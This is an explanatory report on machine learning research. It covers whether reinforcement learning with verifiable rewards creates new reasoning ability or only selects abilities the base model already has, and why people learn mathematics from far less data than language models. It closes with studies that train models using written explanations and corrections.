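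They also compared training to prompting the base model with worked examples. On GSM8K, the prompt raised the base model's accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost as high as the 76.0% from training. On the harder MATH problems, the prompt raised it from 36.0% to 45.2%, but training raised it to 61.4%. A prompt adds no knowledge to the model's parameters, so the GSM8K result is good evidence of selection. Training's further gain on MATH could come from better selection or from new ability.

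### The case for new ability

The best-known argument that reinforcement learning does add reasoning ability comes from ProRL (2025), a study of prolonged reinforcement learning by researchers at NVIDIA. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) summarises ProRL as arguing that earlier experiments ended before new abilities could develop, and that a model trained for longer starts to find solutions in areas it had not explored before.

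*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), a technical report by many of the same researchers, describes such training. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and instruction following, using roughly 16,000 hours of GPU time. Without precautions, the model's answers soon became too uniform for training to continue. To prevent this, the team sampled more randomly, kept a small penalty for departing from a reference model, and periodically replaced that reference with a recent version of the model. First-attempt accuracy rose by 14.7 points in mathematics and 13.9 in programming, and the score on logic puzzles rose by 54.8 points.

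These gains are large for such a small model, but the report gives no comparison at large k, so they could come from selection. Some of the gain on puzzles came from formatting, because the starting model had put its answers between the wrong markers. On the harder puzzle types, the model often made no meaningful progress, which the researchers attribute to missing reasoning skills or background knowledge. Training also skipped any question on which every attempt failed. The starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so the results are weak evidence of what reinforcement learning can do with an ordinary base model.

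*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which shares four authors with ProRL, counted gains and losses separately by recording which questions had at least one verified success before and after training. In the models examined, training produced first successes on some questions, but in the benchmark totals more questions went from having at least one success to having none.

Yao and colleagues offer an explanation of why longer training might change the balance. They analyse a single choice between options and show that, on average, training pushes each option up or down in proportion to

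probability of the option × (its success rate − the average success rate).

Suppose a model can start a solution with one of three methods. At first it chooses A, which works 60% of the time, with probability 0.50; B, which works 10% of the time, with probability 0.49; and C, which works 90% of the time, with probability 0.01. Its average success rate is therefore 35.8%. Training pushes the model toward each method by the method's probability times the gap between its success rate and the average. This push is 0.121 for A and only 0.005 for C, because the model rarely tries C. If training stops while C is still rare, it will have strengthened A even though C works more often.

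If A reaches 98% while B and C are at 1% each, the average success rate is 59.8%, only slightly below A's. The push for A falls to 0.002, while the push for C is 0.003, so C, the best method, now gains fastest. But C can gain only if it appears in the samples. At 1%, it appears in about 15% of groups of 16 attempts, but at one in a million it would almost never appear, and longer training would not help. The analysis also leaves out the penalty for departing from the starting model.

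Du and colleagues have some evidence that longer training improves more than just the formatting of answers. Their model seemed to stop improving because the training schedule gradually reduced the size of each update. When they resumed training for 2,000 steps with the update size held constant, accuracy reached 40.8%, counting correct answers in any format, compared with 30.0% for the base model. These figures fit a test of 120 problems, which would make the gain 13 problems. Nobody checked whether the base model could have solved those 13 with more attempts.

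### How a curriculum brings a solution within reach

A curriculum orders the training problems so that a model learns from easier ones before the hardest. If a problem requires three techniques and the model applies each one correctly 5% of the time, it solves the problem about once in 8,000 attempts. A group of 16 attempts then has a 0.2% chance of containing a success, so in almost every group all the rewards are 0 and the model learns nothing.

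Exercises that need only one of the techniques are much more useful at this stage, because 56% of groups will contain a success. If practice on them raises the model's success rate with each technique to 60%, its success rate on the original problem becomes 0.6³, or 21.6%, and 98% of groups on that problem will contain a success. The reward can then reinforce complete solutions that the model would almost never have found before. The example assumes that the model can transfer the techniques to the harder problem and combine them, which real training doesn't guarantee.

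When no easier problem leads to the solution, part of it has to come from outside the model. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used a stronger model as the teacher. They let the model attempt each training problem 256 times and sorted the problems by how many attempts it needed. They picked 10 problems that it solved only after more than 32 attempts and 10 that it never solved, and fine-tuned it on the teacher's solutions to these 20. They then trained it with GRPO on problems hard enough to be instructive but easy enough for it to solve sometimes. They repeated this cycle three times, sorting the problems again each time.

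The team tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on AIME and MATH problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points, while the curriculum raised it by 9.8 points. Across the five models, the base model failed all 256 attempts at a test problem in 538 cases, and the curriculum-trained model solved 226 of these. The curriculum-trained models also failed in 38 cases where the base model had succeeded. For three of the models, these counts do not match the paper's percentages, although the totals are close.

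This is the clearest evidence that training can extend what a model solves within a fixed number of attempts. It is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, because the teacher's solutions may account for much of the gain and the main comparison doesn't include a model trained only on those solutions. Some starting scores are also surprisingly low. A model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1 solved just 15.2% of the MATH problems on the first attempt, so part of its improvement may come from presenting its answers properly or finishing them within the length limit.

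### A few decisions the base model would not make

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues examined where in a model's answers the gain from reinforcement learning arises. On 120 AIME problems, training with GRPO had raised a 4-billion-parameter base model's first-attempt accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then ran the base and trained models together. When the two preferred different next tokens, they used the trained model's choice, and otherwise the base model continued as usual.

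The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, yet accuracy reached 18.4%, which is 90.5% of the gain. Part of the gain came from the first word, since forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, raised its accuracy to 13.2%. Later tokens contributed more and were harder to imitate. Using the base model's most probable token instead of the trained model's where the two disagreed gave an accuracy of 14.7%. Rules that inserted "Wait", a word that often precedes a check, made the base model worse. In a sample of successful answers, three quarters of the tokens taken from the trained model only changed the wording, so the tokens that mattered are hard to identify.

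In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues made the base model's likely answers even more likely, without using any reward. This helped a little on the easier MATH problems but gave no consistent improvement on the AIME. The result rules out a simple form of selection, in which reinforcement learning only makes likely answers more frequent. That fits the reweighting formula, in which an unlikely answer can become more likely if its reward is high enough.

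At k = 256, the base model solved 61.6% of the AIME problems, the trained model 61.4% and the combination 67.5%. The combination's lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model falls just short of significance. Variety probably helps. On average, 16 answers to a problem began in 15.6 different ways with the base model, 9.7 with the combination and 3.2 with the trained model. The researchers did not show that variety causes the difference, and they say their results do not prove that training creates reasoning the base model could never produce.

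Still, a small number of choices can make a solution too rare to find by sampling in practice, even when the base model often makes each one correctly. If a solution depends on ten choices, and the base model makes each correctly 30% of the time, it will make all ten correctly about once in 170,000 attempts.

### Which disagreements are about definitions

The studies differ in so many ways that their headline conclusions are hard to compare. The table lists the main differences.

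| Study | Parameters | Training | Tasks compared | Largest k | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | 7–32 billion | Verifiable rewards, up to 450 steps in their own runs | Mathematics, programming, images | 1,024 | Base model usually level or ahead |
| *Scaling Up RL* | 1.5 billion | Eight successive runs on five kinds of task | Mathematics, programming, science, logic, instructions | 1 | Large gains, reach not tested |
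| Cai and colleagues | 7–8 billion | Three rounds of teacher's solutions and GRPO | Mathematics | 256 | Trained model ahead by 9.8 points |
| Du and colleagues | 1.5 billion | Short runs, and one extended by 2,000 steps | 29 GSM8K problems | 64 | Base model solves all 29 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 4 and 8 billion | GRPO, 460 steps for the smaller model | AIME | 256 | Base and trained models about level |

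Researchers disagree partly about how rare a solution must be before it counts as absent. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so even a very weak one would write any proof given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on numbers of attempts that are practical to run. Yao and colleagues propose that a model's reach expands when the probability of a correct choice rises above 1/k. If training raises a model's success rate on a problem from one in 10,000 to one in 10, its chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) rises from 2.5% to almost 100%. Two researchers who agree on all these measurements could still describe the change differently, one as selection, because the solution was already possible, and the other as a new ability.

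Yue and colleagues and Cai and colleagues both found that a stronger model's solutions can teach a smaller model to solve problems it otherwise couldn't. They reach opposite answers to nearly the same question because they also differ in whether they count training that includes such solutions as reinforcement learning. Davis and Recht allow for learning from outside solutions too when they mention correct answers from the engineer.

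Other disagreements are factual. Researchers don't yet know whether long training without a teacher lets a model solve problems that its base model fails in hundreds of attempts, or whether the loss of variety is avoidable. The overfitting in the experiment by Yue and colleagues suggests that some of this loss is avoidable. A good test would compare a base model with the same model after ProRL-style training, giving both the same number of attempts at problems that can't be solved by a lucky guess, such as writing programs or formal proofs.

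### From small open models to the strongest ones

None of these studies tested a model with more than 32 billion parameters, and most used 8 billion or fewer. Larger models could give a different result. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning did little for its smaller early models but worked very well with a much larger one. A stronger base model will solve more of the hard problems at least occasionally, so training has more successes to reinforce, and a large company can train for longer and sample more attempts. But Yue and colleagues still saw the base model overtake the trained one at 32 billion parameters.

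Evidence from commercial models is indirect. RLHF left GPT-4's average exam score almost unchanged, but that training used human preferences and did not focus on reasoning. Most of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came from post-training and longer reasoning, but these may have brought out existing abilities or added new ones.

OpenAI's internal model has since proved theorems that nobody had proved before, so it can't have copied those proofs from its training text. Its base model might in principle have written the same proofs once in many billions of attempts. Outsiders can't measure the base model's pass@k because OpenAI has not released it. For proofs this long, even OpenAI could not sample enough attempts to distinguish a tiny probability from zero.

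## Why people learn mathematics from far less data

Current models train on trillions of tokens before they can solve enough problems for reinforcement learning to work. People learn algebra after hearing and reading a tiny fraction of that. Feedback that resembles teaching might let models learn from less data if teaching accounts for much of the difference, but better feedback will help less if the difference comes from evolution, the senses or the way brains learn.

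### How much language people and models receive

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, from June 2026, Patel assumes that a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour, or around 200 million by adulthood. (Sixteen waking hours a day for 18 years gives 210 million.) He estimates that leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens and calls the difference close to a million-fold. The ratio is that high only near the top of his range, since 20 trillion tokens is 100,000 times as much as 200 million.

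Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimated that a child hears between about 100,000 and a million words a month, depending on how much people talk around them. Reading two or three books a week adds roughly 10 million words a year. The table compares his estimates with the training data of GPT-3 and of Qwen 3, a recent open model. The figure for Qwen 3 comes from a 2026 essay on LessWrong, a discussion site where many AI safety researchers write.

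| Learner | Words or tokens |
|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little speech | 6 million |
| Five-year-old who hears a lot of speech | 60 million |
| Twenty-year-old who heard little speech and doesn't read | 30 million |
| Twenty-year-old who heard a lot of speech and reads two or three books a week | 400 million |
| GPT-3 | 500 billion |
| Qwen 3 | 36 trillion |

Qwen 3 therefore had about 90,000 times as much text as the well-read adult, and over a million times as much as the adult with the least exposure. Many tokens are shorter than a word, but that hardly matters with ratios this large. The Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots* (2025) says that a person who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. At 2,000 words an hour, a person would take in only about a trillion words in that time, and would need some 3 million years to get through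 Qwen 3's training text.

These ratios overstate how much text a model needs to learn what one adult knows. A model trained on a large corpus also learns dozens of languages, several programming languages and more facts than anyone could remember. A fairer test is to train a model on roughly as much language as a child gets and compare what each has learned.

### Models trained on a child's share of words

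The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, is such a test. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, roughly as many as a person has encountered by the age of 13, or on at most 10 million in a smaller track. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 rules, which also limit repetition by allowing a model in the larger track to process at most a billion words, or ten passes through the corpus. Entrants can assemble their own corpus or use the organisers', which includes 29 million words of speech to children, 26 million of children's stories and 20 million of film subtitles.

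GPT-BERT won in 2024. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* (2025) explains that it is trained both to predict the next word and to fill in words missing from the middle of a sentence. The organisers used it as a baseline in 2025, and no new entry in the larger track beat it. Its best version averaged 63.0 on the language tests, compared with 58.4 for the best new entry and 55.4 for a small GPT-2 with ordinary training.

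GPT-BERT also scored up to 57.3 after training on only 10 million words, which is higher than GPT-2's score after training on 100 million. On these tests, a better training method raised scores more than a tenfold increase in data did. Many teams ordered the training text from simple to difficult, as in teaching children to read, but this seldom helped. Changes to the network or its training objective worked better.

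The models learned grammar well. Some did about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters at picking the grammatical sentence from a pair. They did worse than people on tests of understanding, such as whether one sentence follows from another, and their scores on basic world knowledge were barely above the 50% that guessing would give. Charpentier and colleagues had hoped to test the models by putting instructions or examples in the prompt, but the models could not reliably learn that way. Earlier research had suggested that the necessary mechanism develops only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. By contrast, Frank points out that even a child who has heard relatively little language can learn the rules of a new board game.

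Frank also warns that such comparisons can be unfair to models, because researchers usually give children simple tasks with plenty of support and give models complex tasks in text alone. The BabyLM tests don't include mathematics, so they provide little evidence of how much text a model would need to learn algebra. *BabyLM Turns 4* (2026) announces this year's competition, which keeps the 100-million-word limit and adds a multilingual track.

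### Could a larger model close the gap?

Larger models need less data to reach a given loss, and the brain is very large. Patel compares its roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, with about 5 trillion parameters in a leading model. By that count the brain is 20 times larger, though nobody knows whether one synapse is equivalent to one parameter.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), usually called the Chinchilla paper after the model it introduced, provides a formula for estimating the effect of size:

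loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited data. The researchers fitted the constants to the results of more than 400 training runs and found α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

Patel uses the formula to ask how much data an infinitely large model would save. He starts from a compute-optimal model, which has the lowest loss possible for a given amount of computation. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so with a fixed budget, making the model 1% larger means using about 1% less data. The larger model reduces the size term by α%, and the smaller dataset increases the data term by β%. At the best split these two effects cancel, a condition that *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal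 Scaling* (2025) derives with calculus:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.

The size term is therefore β/α, or 0.82, times the data term, and together they come to 1.82 times the data term. An infinitely large model has no size term. It can reach the same loss with a data term 1.82 times as large, which requires

1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

times less data. Patel rounds this to 10. The 20-fold increase in size that his comparison with the brain suggests would save a factor of 4.5.

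He adds that other constants would not change the conclusion, and this is easy to check. If α and β are equal, as they roughly are in later fits, the saving is a factor of 2^(1/β), which is 12 for β = 0.28 and 7 for β = 0.35. A 1,000-fold saving would require a β of about 0.1.

The maximum saving depends more on the starting model than on the formula's constants. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers train many small models on far more data than is compute-optimal, because small models are cheaper to run. More of the remaining loss in such models comes from their size, so a larger model could save more data. The formula gives a maximum saving of 29 times for a model trained on ten times the compute-optimal amount of data for its size, and 140 times for one trained on a hundred times the compute-optimal amount. These savings are much larger than Patel's figure but still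 far smaller than the difference between Qwen 3 and a well-read adult.

The formula assumes that size and data contribute separately to the loss, and that the architecture, training method and type of text stay the same. It may also fail far outside the range of the original experiments, and an infinitely large model is the extreme case. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions got worse as the target runs used increasingly more computation than the runs it was fitted to. Gwern (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, speculates that huge networks trained differently, with large updates on small and varied datasets, might generalise as people do, though he rates this idea "unlikely".

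The calculation is therefore good evidence that making today's models larger would not make them as sample-efficient as people. It can't rule out that a better training method would, and GPT-BERT's results show what such a method can do on a small scale. Patel himself concludes that people are on a different scaling curve.

### How much practice a mathematical skill takes

The best counts of human practice come from tutoring software, which records every attempt. Koedinger and colleagues (2023) analysed 1.3 million attempts by almost 7,000 students, from primary school to college, in mathematics, science and languages. They divided each subject into small skills, such as finding the area of a circle. *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* (Lee, Klotz and colleagues, 2026) summarises their results: a typical student got 65% of problems right on the first attempt at a skill and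 needed about seven attempts to reach 80%.

Students differed much more in where they started than in how fast they improved. A student at the 25th percentile for starting knowledge needed about 13 attempts to reach 80%, while one at the 75th percentile needed about 4. For learning rate, the figures were 8 and 7. Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali (2024), in *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*, found the same pattern among more than 15,000 students working on six geometry topics. Their estimates imply that the average student needed between zero and eight attempts to reach 80%, depending on the topic. All three researchers work for Carnegie Learning, which makes the tutoring software they studied.

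In *Critique of Paper*, the mathematics teacher Justin Skycak objects that the count begins too late, because students had already read a text or heard a lecture before their first recorded attempt. He compares a student who starts at 75% and reaches 80% after three or four problems with another who starts at 55% and needs 13 to get there. They learn at almost the same rate, 0.08 and 0.09 log-odds per problem. But the first student may have started higher because they learned more from the lecture, and the study would count this as prior knowledge.

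Lee and colleagues found another problem when they refitted the model to each student's first ten attempts at a skill. The estimated spread in learning rates more than doubled in the typical dataset, while the spread in starting knowledge hardly changed. The average learning rate also rose. One likely reason is that people learn fastest at the beginning, so a straight line through hundreds of attempts hides much of the early learning and the differences in it between students.

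These objections weaken the claim that everyone learns at a similar rate, but they don't make human practice look any more like a model's. The totals vary widely even in Skycak's own examples. His accelerated class worked through about 4,000 calculus problems and averaged 3.6 out of 5 on the Advanced Placement exam. A gifted student he taught for an hour a week solved about 400 problems, took a few practice exams, and scored 5. That student had also talked about mathematics with him every week for the previous three years, so the problem count leaves out a lot of teaching.

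The students in Koedinger's data also had good teaching. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *The Myth of the Fast Learner*, they learned by answering questions and got immediate feedback. The software could also explain an error or show a correct solution when a student needed one. The data don't show how many attempts the same students would have needed if told only "right" or "wrong", so they can't show how much of the efficiency comes from teaching.

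Other evidence suggests that explanations help less than one might expect unless students also practise. A correspondent quoted by Skycak cites studies in which students learned up to six times as much from practice questions as from reading and videos. *Contextual factors affecting hint utility* describes a trial of online mathematics exercises in which students who could get hints on the first three problems took significantly longer to finish and did no better.

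Complicated procedures take people much longer to learn than single skills. *Teaching Autoregressive Language Models Complex Tasks By Demonstration* (Recchia, 2021) cites a study of 56 French children aged 10 and 11, most of whom had started learning long division a year earlier. Depending on the problem, between 21% and 73% of their answers were right. Recchia fine-tuned a small language model on 200 long-division problems with every step written out, and the model found the correct remainder more than 80% of the time. An earlier model had scored below 40% after training on 2 million problems with answers but no steps.

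Those 200 demonstrations replaced a great many bare answers, so part of the data gap depends on what each example contains. However, Recchia's model had already learned from ordinary text, while the earlier one started from scratch. It also went through each demonstration 50 to 150 times, which no child would do.

### How much practice a model gets

DeepSeek-R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts during reinforcement learning, roughly 1,300 times the number of problems that Skycak's students solved. Its base model had already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Patel says that a student might try a textbook problem once or twice, whereas developers have a model try each problem hundreds or thousands of times. DeepSeek sampled 16 attempts each time a question came up, so a question would have to come up many times to get hundreds of attempts.

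The comparison is uneven because the model learned to solve competition problems well beyond a first calculus course, while also learning programming and science. More importantly, it wrote all 5.3 million attempts itself. For mathematics, people supplied only 26,000 questions and their answers, about six times as many problems as one of Skycak's students solved. If we count only what people have to provide, reinforcement learning looks far less wasteful, and most of the gap comes from pretraining. One of the main disagreements about why people need so little data is whether to count a learner's own attempts.

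### What people already know

The LessWrong essay argues that most of the gap comes from unfairly comparing an experienced person with a network that starts with random parameters. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, but only after about 16 years of seeing, moving and watching other people drive.

The essay cites a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues redrew a video game so that players could no longer recognise its ladders, enemies and other objects. With the main visual cues hidden, people took more than 20 minutes to finish, up from under 2. Removing such cues hardly affected an AI agent on a similar game, because it had never relied on them. The experiment shows that much of people's speed on a new task comes from what they already know. The players still understood space and physics, so the experiment can't show how slow they would be with no prior knowledge.

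Prior knowledge matters in arithmetic too. Weitekamp, MacLellan and colleagues note in *Decomposed Inductive Procedure Learning* that students typically master a skill in about a dozen attempts or fewer, while reinforcement learning often needs tens of thousands to millions of examples. In their fractions exercise, a reinforcement-learning agent has to choose among 2,702 actions, nearly all of which write a number from 1 to 450 in one of six boxes, and it is not told even that 7 is one more than 6.

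Their alternative divides the work among three learning mechanisms, which learn how to calculate a result, where on the page to apply the calculation, and when to do so. Each added mechanism improved data efficiency by several orders of magnitude, and the full system learned about as efficiently as students. Weitekamp and colleagues attribute this to the division of labour. But the first mechanism can already add and multiply, so including it also gives the learner knowledge that the agent lacks. The experiment therefore doesn't fully separate the effect of dividing the work from the effect of this prior knowledge.

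People may inherit some of what they know, but Patel argues that the human genome is too small to hold anything like a pretrained model. Its 3 billion base pairs can store about 750 megabytes (Patel says 3 gigabytes), and only 1–2% of them code for proteins, while a leading model takes up terabytes. He thinks evolution is more likely to have found good settings and objectives for learning.

A small amount of inherited structure can still speed up learning. The LessWrong essay describes an experiment in which researchers first trained a network on 160 million tokens of artificial patterns, each generated by a simple hidden rule. The network then learned from ordinary text up to 1.6 times as fast, and did better than one first trained on 1.6 billion tokens of web text. This gain is useful but tiny compared with the 90,000-fold gap.

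Patel's better argument is about learning after education. An experienced programmer does not need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language, but a pretrained model needs a lot of expert data for each new skill. The essay answers that a model can use unfamiliar software correctly after reading its documentation once. Both observations can be true, because what a model learns from its prompt does not change its parameters. The model will need the documentation again in the next conversation, whereas a programmer will remember at least some of it.

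### Experience through the senses

Children also see, hear and touch the things that people talk about. The LessWrong essay estimates that a child's eyes send about 2.4 × 10^15 bits to the brain by age 12, around 15 times the information in the largest open text corpora. By this measure, the child has received more data than the model.

Byrnes objects that more than 99% of sensory data is visual, yet people blind from birth are about as intelligent as everyone else, except at tasks that directly depend on sight. If his percentage is right, a blind child receives less than a sixth of the information in such a corpus. Patel makes the same argument and adds that deaf people who communicate by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. Neither names a study, but blind people do learn mathematics, so abundant visual data cannot be necessary for learning it.

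The senses may still be important. Blind children can count objects by touch and hear people talk about what they are holding, and a modest amount of such experience may be enough to connect words with things. Attempts to give models something similar have not worked well so far. No entry in the BabyLM track that combines text with captioned images beat the organisers' own models in 2024 or 2025, though captioned images are a poor substitute for handling an object while someone talks about it.

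### Choosing, rehearsing and being taught

People can also decide what to learn next. A commenter on the LessWrong essay argues that this helps people look for information they lack and get feedback on their mistakes, while pretraining gives a model the same text regardless of what it has already learned. Caroline Rowland of the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics and her colleagues also argue that children learn quickly because they actively explore with all their senses.

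It is less clear that students choose well what to practise. *An In Vivo Study of Self-Regulated Study Sequencing in Introductory Psychology Courses* found that students who could order their own practice stayed with the same concept on 64% of problems, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random. They may have been practising what they hadn't yet mastered, or they may have preferred familiar material.

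People may also get more out of each experience by replaying it or imagining what might have happened. Some AI systems do this. EfficientZero V2 learns a model of a video game and practises inside it, and after the equivalent of two hours' real play it beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games. It did very badly on some games that require long exploration, scoring 100 on one where people score about 70,000. Language models can also reuse their data. Training on a text four times lowers the loss almost as much as training once on four times as much new text. Developers have had little reason to go further while new text was plentiful.

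Byrnes doubts that this explains the human advantage. A person replaying a memory is mostly not taking in anything new, so mental practice uses up time that could have gone to real experience, and he doesn't find it plausible that people run unconscious simulations much faster than real life. He also thinks that imagined practice should count. The chess and Go program AlphaZero played 40 million games against itself, and he would still consider that number important even if most of the games had taken place inside a learned model of the rules. By his way of counting, DeepSeek's 5.3 million attempts belong in the comparison too.

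The remaining explanation is teaching. Frank lists social interaction as one of three possible explanations, along with innate knowledge and sensory experience, because adults simplify their speech and respond to what a child says. But the evidence from first-language learning is weak. The Transmitter reports that children learn language at nearly the same rate across cultures, even though cultures differ greatly in how much adults speak directly to children. According to the LessWrong essay, a planned curriculum probably doesn't matter much either, since children learn most things without one.

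Mathematics may differ from a first language, which children pick up from the conversations around them. Few would work out long division or calculus that way. Mathematicians took centuries to develop methods that a teacher can now explain in an afternoon, so a student is spared a great deal of searching. Models get much of this benefit too, because their training data includes textbooks. But textbooks don't give them a teacher who notices their particular mistakes. The studies of tutoring software can't show how much such help contributes, because every student in them received it. Experiments that give models a teacher test this more directly.

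### How much of the gap is real

The LessWrong essay concludes that the rest of the gap exists mostly because developers haven't yet combined familiar techniques, such as larger models, replay, learned world models and continual learning. Most of these save data by using more computation. For self-driving cars, the essay also attributes the gap to model size, because a Tesla's computer has room for about 32 billion parameters, thousands of times fewer than the brain has synapses.

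Byrnes agrees that comparing 30 hours of driving lessons with millions of hours of training data is misleading. He proposes a fairer test, in which a general learning program spends the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then gets 30 hours in a real car. He argues that no existing program would then drive as well as a person, because if one could, companies would have used it instead of collecting billions of miles of data. In reply, the essay's author accepted that some algorithmic ideas are still missing, but estimated a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 would learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving experience.

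Both sides accept that prior experience explains many of the most extreme ratios and think that current methods lack something. They disagree about how unfamiliar the missing part will be. For mathematics, the evidence suggests that people need less data because they start with useful knowledge, learn from explanations as well as results, and keep what they learn, but nobody has measured how much each of these contributes.

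### When one training run serves many users

Inefficient learning matters less when a developer pays for it only once. Suppose a person needs 100 practice problems to learn a skill and a model needs 10 million. If 10 million people use the model, its training comes to one problem per user. The LessWrong essay argues that a model could automate many jobs even if it stayed 100 times less data-efficient than people. People would keep an advantage mainly in work that changes faster than developers can retrain a model.

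Patel thinks many jobs are like that, including software engineering, and he would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it is now. He says the AI companies plan to automate AI research first, then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. He leaves open whether models that learn so inefficiently can do that.

Language models need far more data than people do to learn mathematics, but this has been less of an obstacle than one might expect, because a program can check as many attempts as a model makes. The need for data matters more where feedback has to come from a few people. If only three specialists know that a common claim in their field is wrong, they can explain the error to a student in a few minutes, but they may not have time to label the thousands of answers a reward model would need.

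## Can models be taught with explanations and corrections?

A specialist who picks the better of two answers gives a model at most one bit of information, and disagreement between raters reduces this. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023), annotators who compared summaries agreed 70% of the time. If each annotator departs from a shared standard independently and equally often, one choice gives only about 0.3 bits of information about that standard. In a written comment, the specialist can name the mistake and describe the repair. Identifying one of ten lines in a program and one of eight possible repairs, for example, takes 6.3 bits.

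Comments also take more work, which is worthwhile only if the model can act on them. In *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023), annotators took an average of 27 minutes to comment on a faulty program and repair it.

### From a comment to a training example

Both papers use a method called imitation learning from language feedback. For summaries, it works as follows:

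1. A version of GPT-3 that follows instructions summarises a post from the website Reddit.
2. A person comments on the summary's most important shortcoming, such as a missing fact.
3. The model rewrites the summary five times with the comment in its prompt.
4. The same model estimates how likely each rewrite is to follow the comment, and the highest-scoring rewrite becomes a training example.
5. The researchers fine-tune GPT-3 to write that summary from the post alone.

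Because the comment is missing in the last step, GPT-3 has to learn to write the improved version straight away.

The team collected comments on 5,000 draft summaries and used them to fine-tune a model, then had people rank summaries of 698 other posts. People preferred this model's summary to a human-written one 31.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% for a model fine-tuned on human-written summaries and 22.5% for the model that wrote the drafts. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so it is uncertain whether training with comments works better than training on human-written summaries.

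Comparisons worked better than comments alone. When a reward model trained on comparisons chose the best of 64 summaries, its choice beat the summaries from every fine-tuned model. When it chose from 64 summaries by the model trained on comments, people preferred its choice to a human-written summary 50.8% of the time, which suggests that comments and comparisons taught different things.

The comments account for only part of the improvement in the rewrites. People preferred a rewrite to the draft 59.4% of the time even when the model had only been told to improve it. Adding the comment raised this to 63.9%, and choosing the best of five rewrites raised it to 69.1%. The chosen rewrites fixed the main fault 57.4% of the time, compared with 30.8% for rewrites made without the comment. Smaller models could hardly use corrections. When told to remove up to three particular offensive words from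 a sentence, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, and the 6.7-billion-parameter version did so 8.2% of the time.

For code, Chen and colleagues used unit tests instead of the model's own judgement to evaluate its rewrites. In one task, a program had to add the three lowest positive numbers in a list, but it sorted the list and added the first three. The annotator wrote that the program had to disregard negatives and 0, and the repaired version included a line that removed them.

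The researchers used beginners' Python tasks that a 6.1-billion-parameter model had failed in all 30 attempts, so rewarding it only for working programs would have taught it nothing. They first trained a copy of the model to repair faulty programs, using human comments and repairs for 44 tasks. Given human comments on 128 more tasks, this copy produced a working program in 19% of its attempts and solved 78 of the tasks at least once. The researchers then fine-tuned the original model on one working program for each of those 78 tasks and tested it on 100 others. The table gives the results as percentages.

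| Fine-tuning data | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 59 |
| The dataset's reference programs | 22 | 63 |
| Human repairs | 33 | 68 |
| Model's repairs, from human comments | 36 | 68 |
| InstructGPT's repairs, from its own comments | 25 | 59 |

Corrected versions of the model's own programs helped far more than reference programs written from scratch. Chen and colleagues suggest that the repairs were easier to learn from because they were closer to what the model already wrote. With only 100 test tasks, the three-point lead over human repairs could be due to chance. The researchers' count of 122 comments leaves out those that people wrote for the 50 tasks on which no repair worked.

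The content of the comments mattered. Before the model had any training in making repairs, giving it comments meant for other programs reduced its chance of a successful repair within ten attempts from 13.8% to 4.0%. InstructGPT's comments were poor by comparison. In a sample of 50, it found nothing to fix in 14% of cases and wrote comments unrelated to the program in 8%.

### Lessons from a teacher who has the answer

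More recent methods let a model write the comments. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, February 2026) turned ordinary problems with known answers into lessons. A student model attempts a problem and a program checks the answer. If the answer is wrong, a teacher model gives a hint and the student tries again, until it succeeds or runs out of turns. The teacher can be the same model as the student because its prompt also contains the reference solution or the results of hidden unit tests. The teacher is told not to reveal the answer, and the researchers' checks flagged a leak in 0.3% of cases.

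The leading models they tested made limited use of this help. GPT-5 and three Gemini 2.5 models still failed to solve many hard problems in mathematics, programming and abstract reasoning after several hints, although GPT-5 did better than the others. In one example, the teacher told Gemini 2.5 Flash which assumption had caused its error. The model repeated its formula with a justification, then gave it a third time without any reasoning.

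The team then trained Gemini 2.5 Flash by reinforcement learning on whole mathematics lessons, with a reward of 1 if the student eventually reached the right answer and 0 otherwise. With hints, the trained model nearly matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on HardMath2, a set of graduate-level applied mathematics problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning on single attempts helped only slightly.

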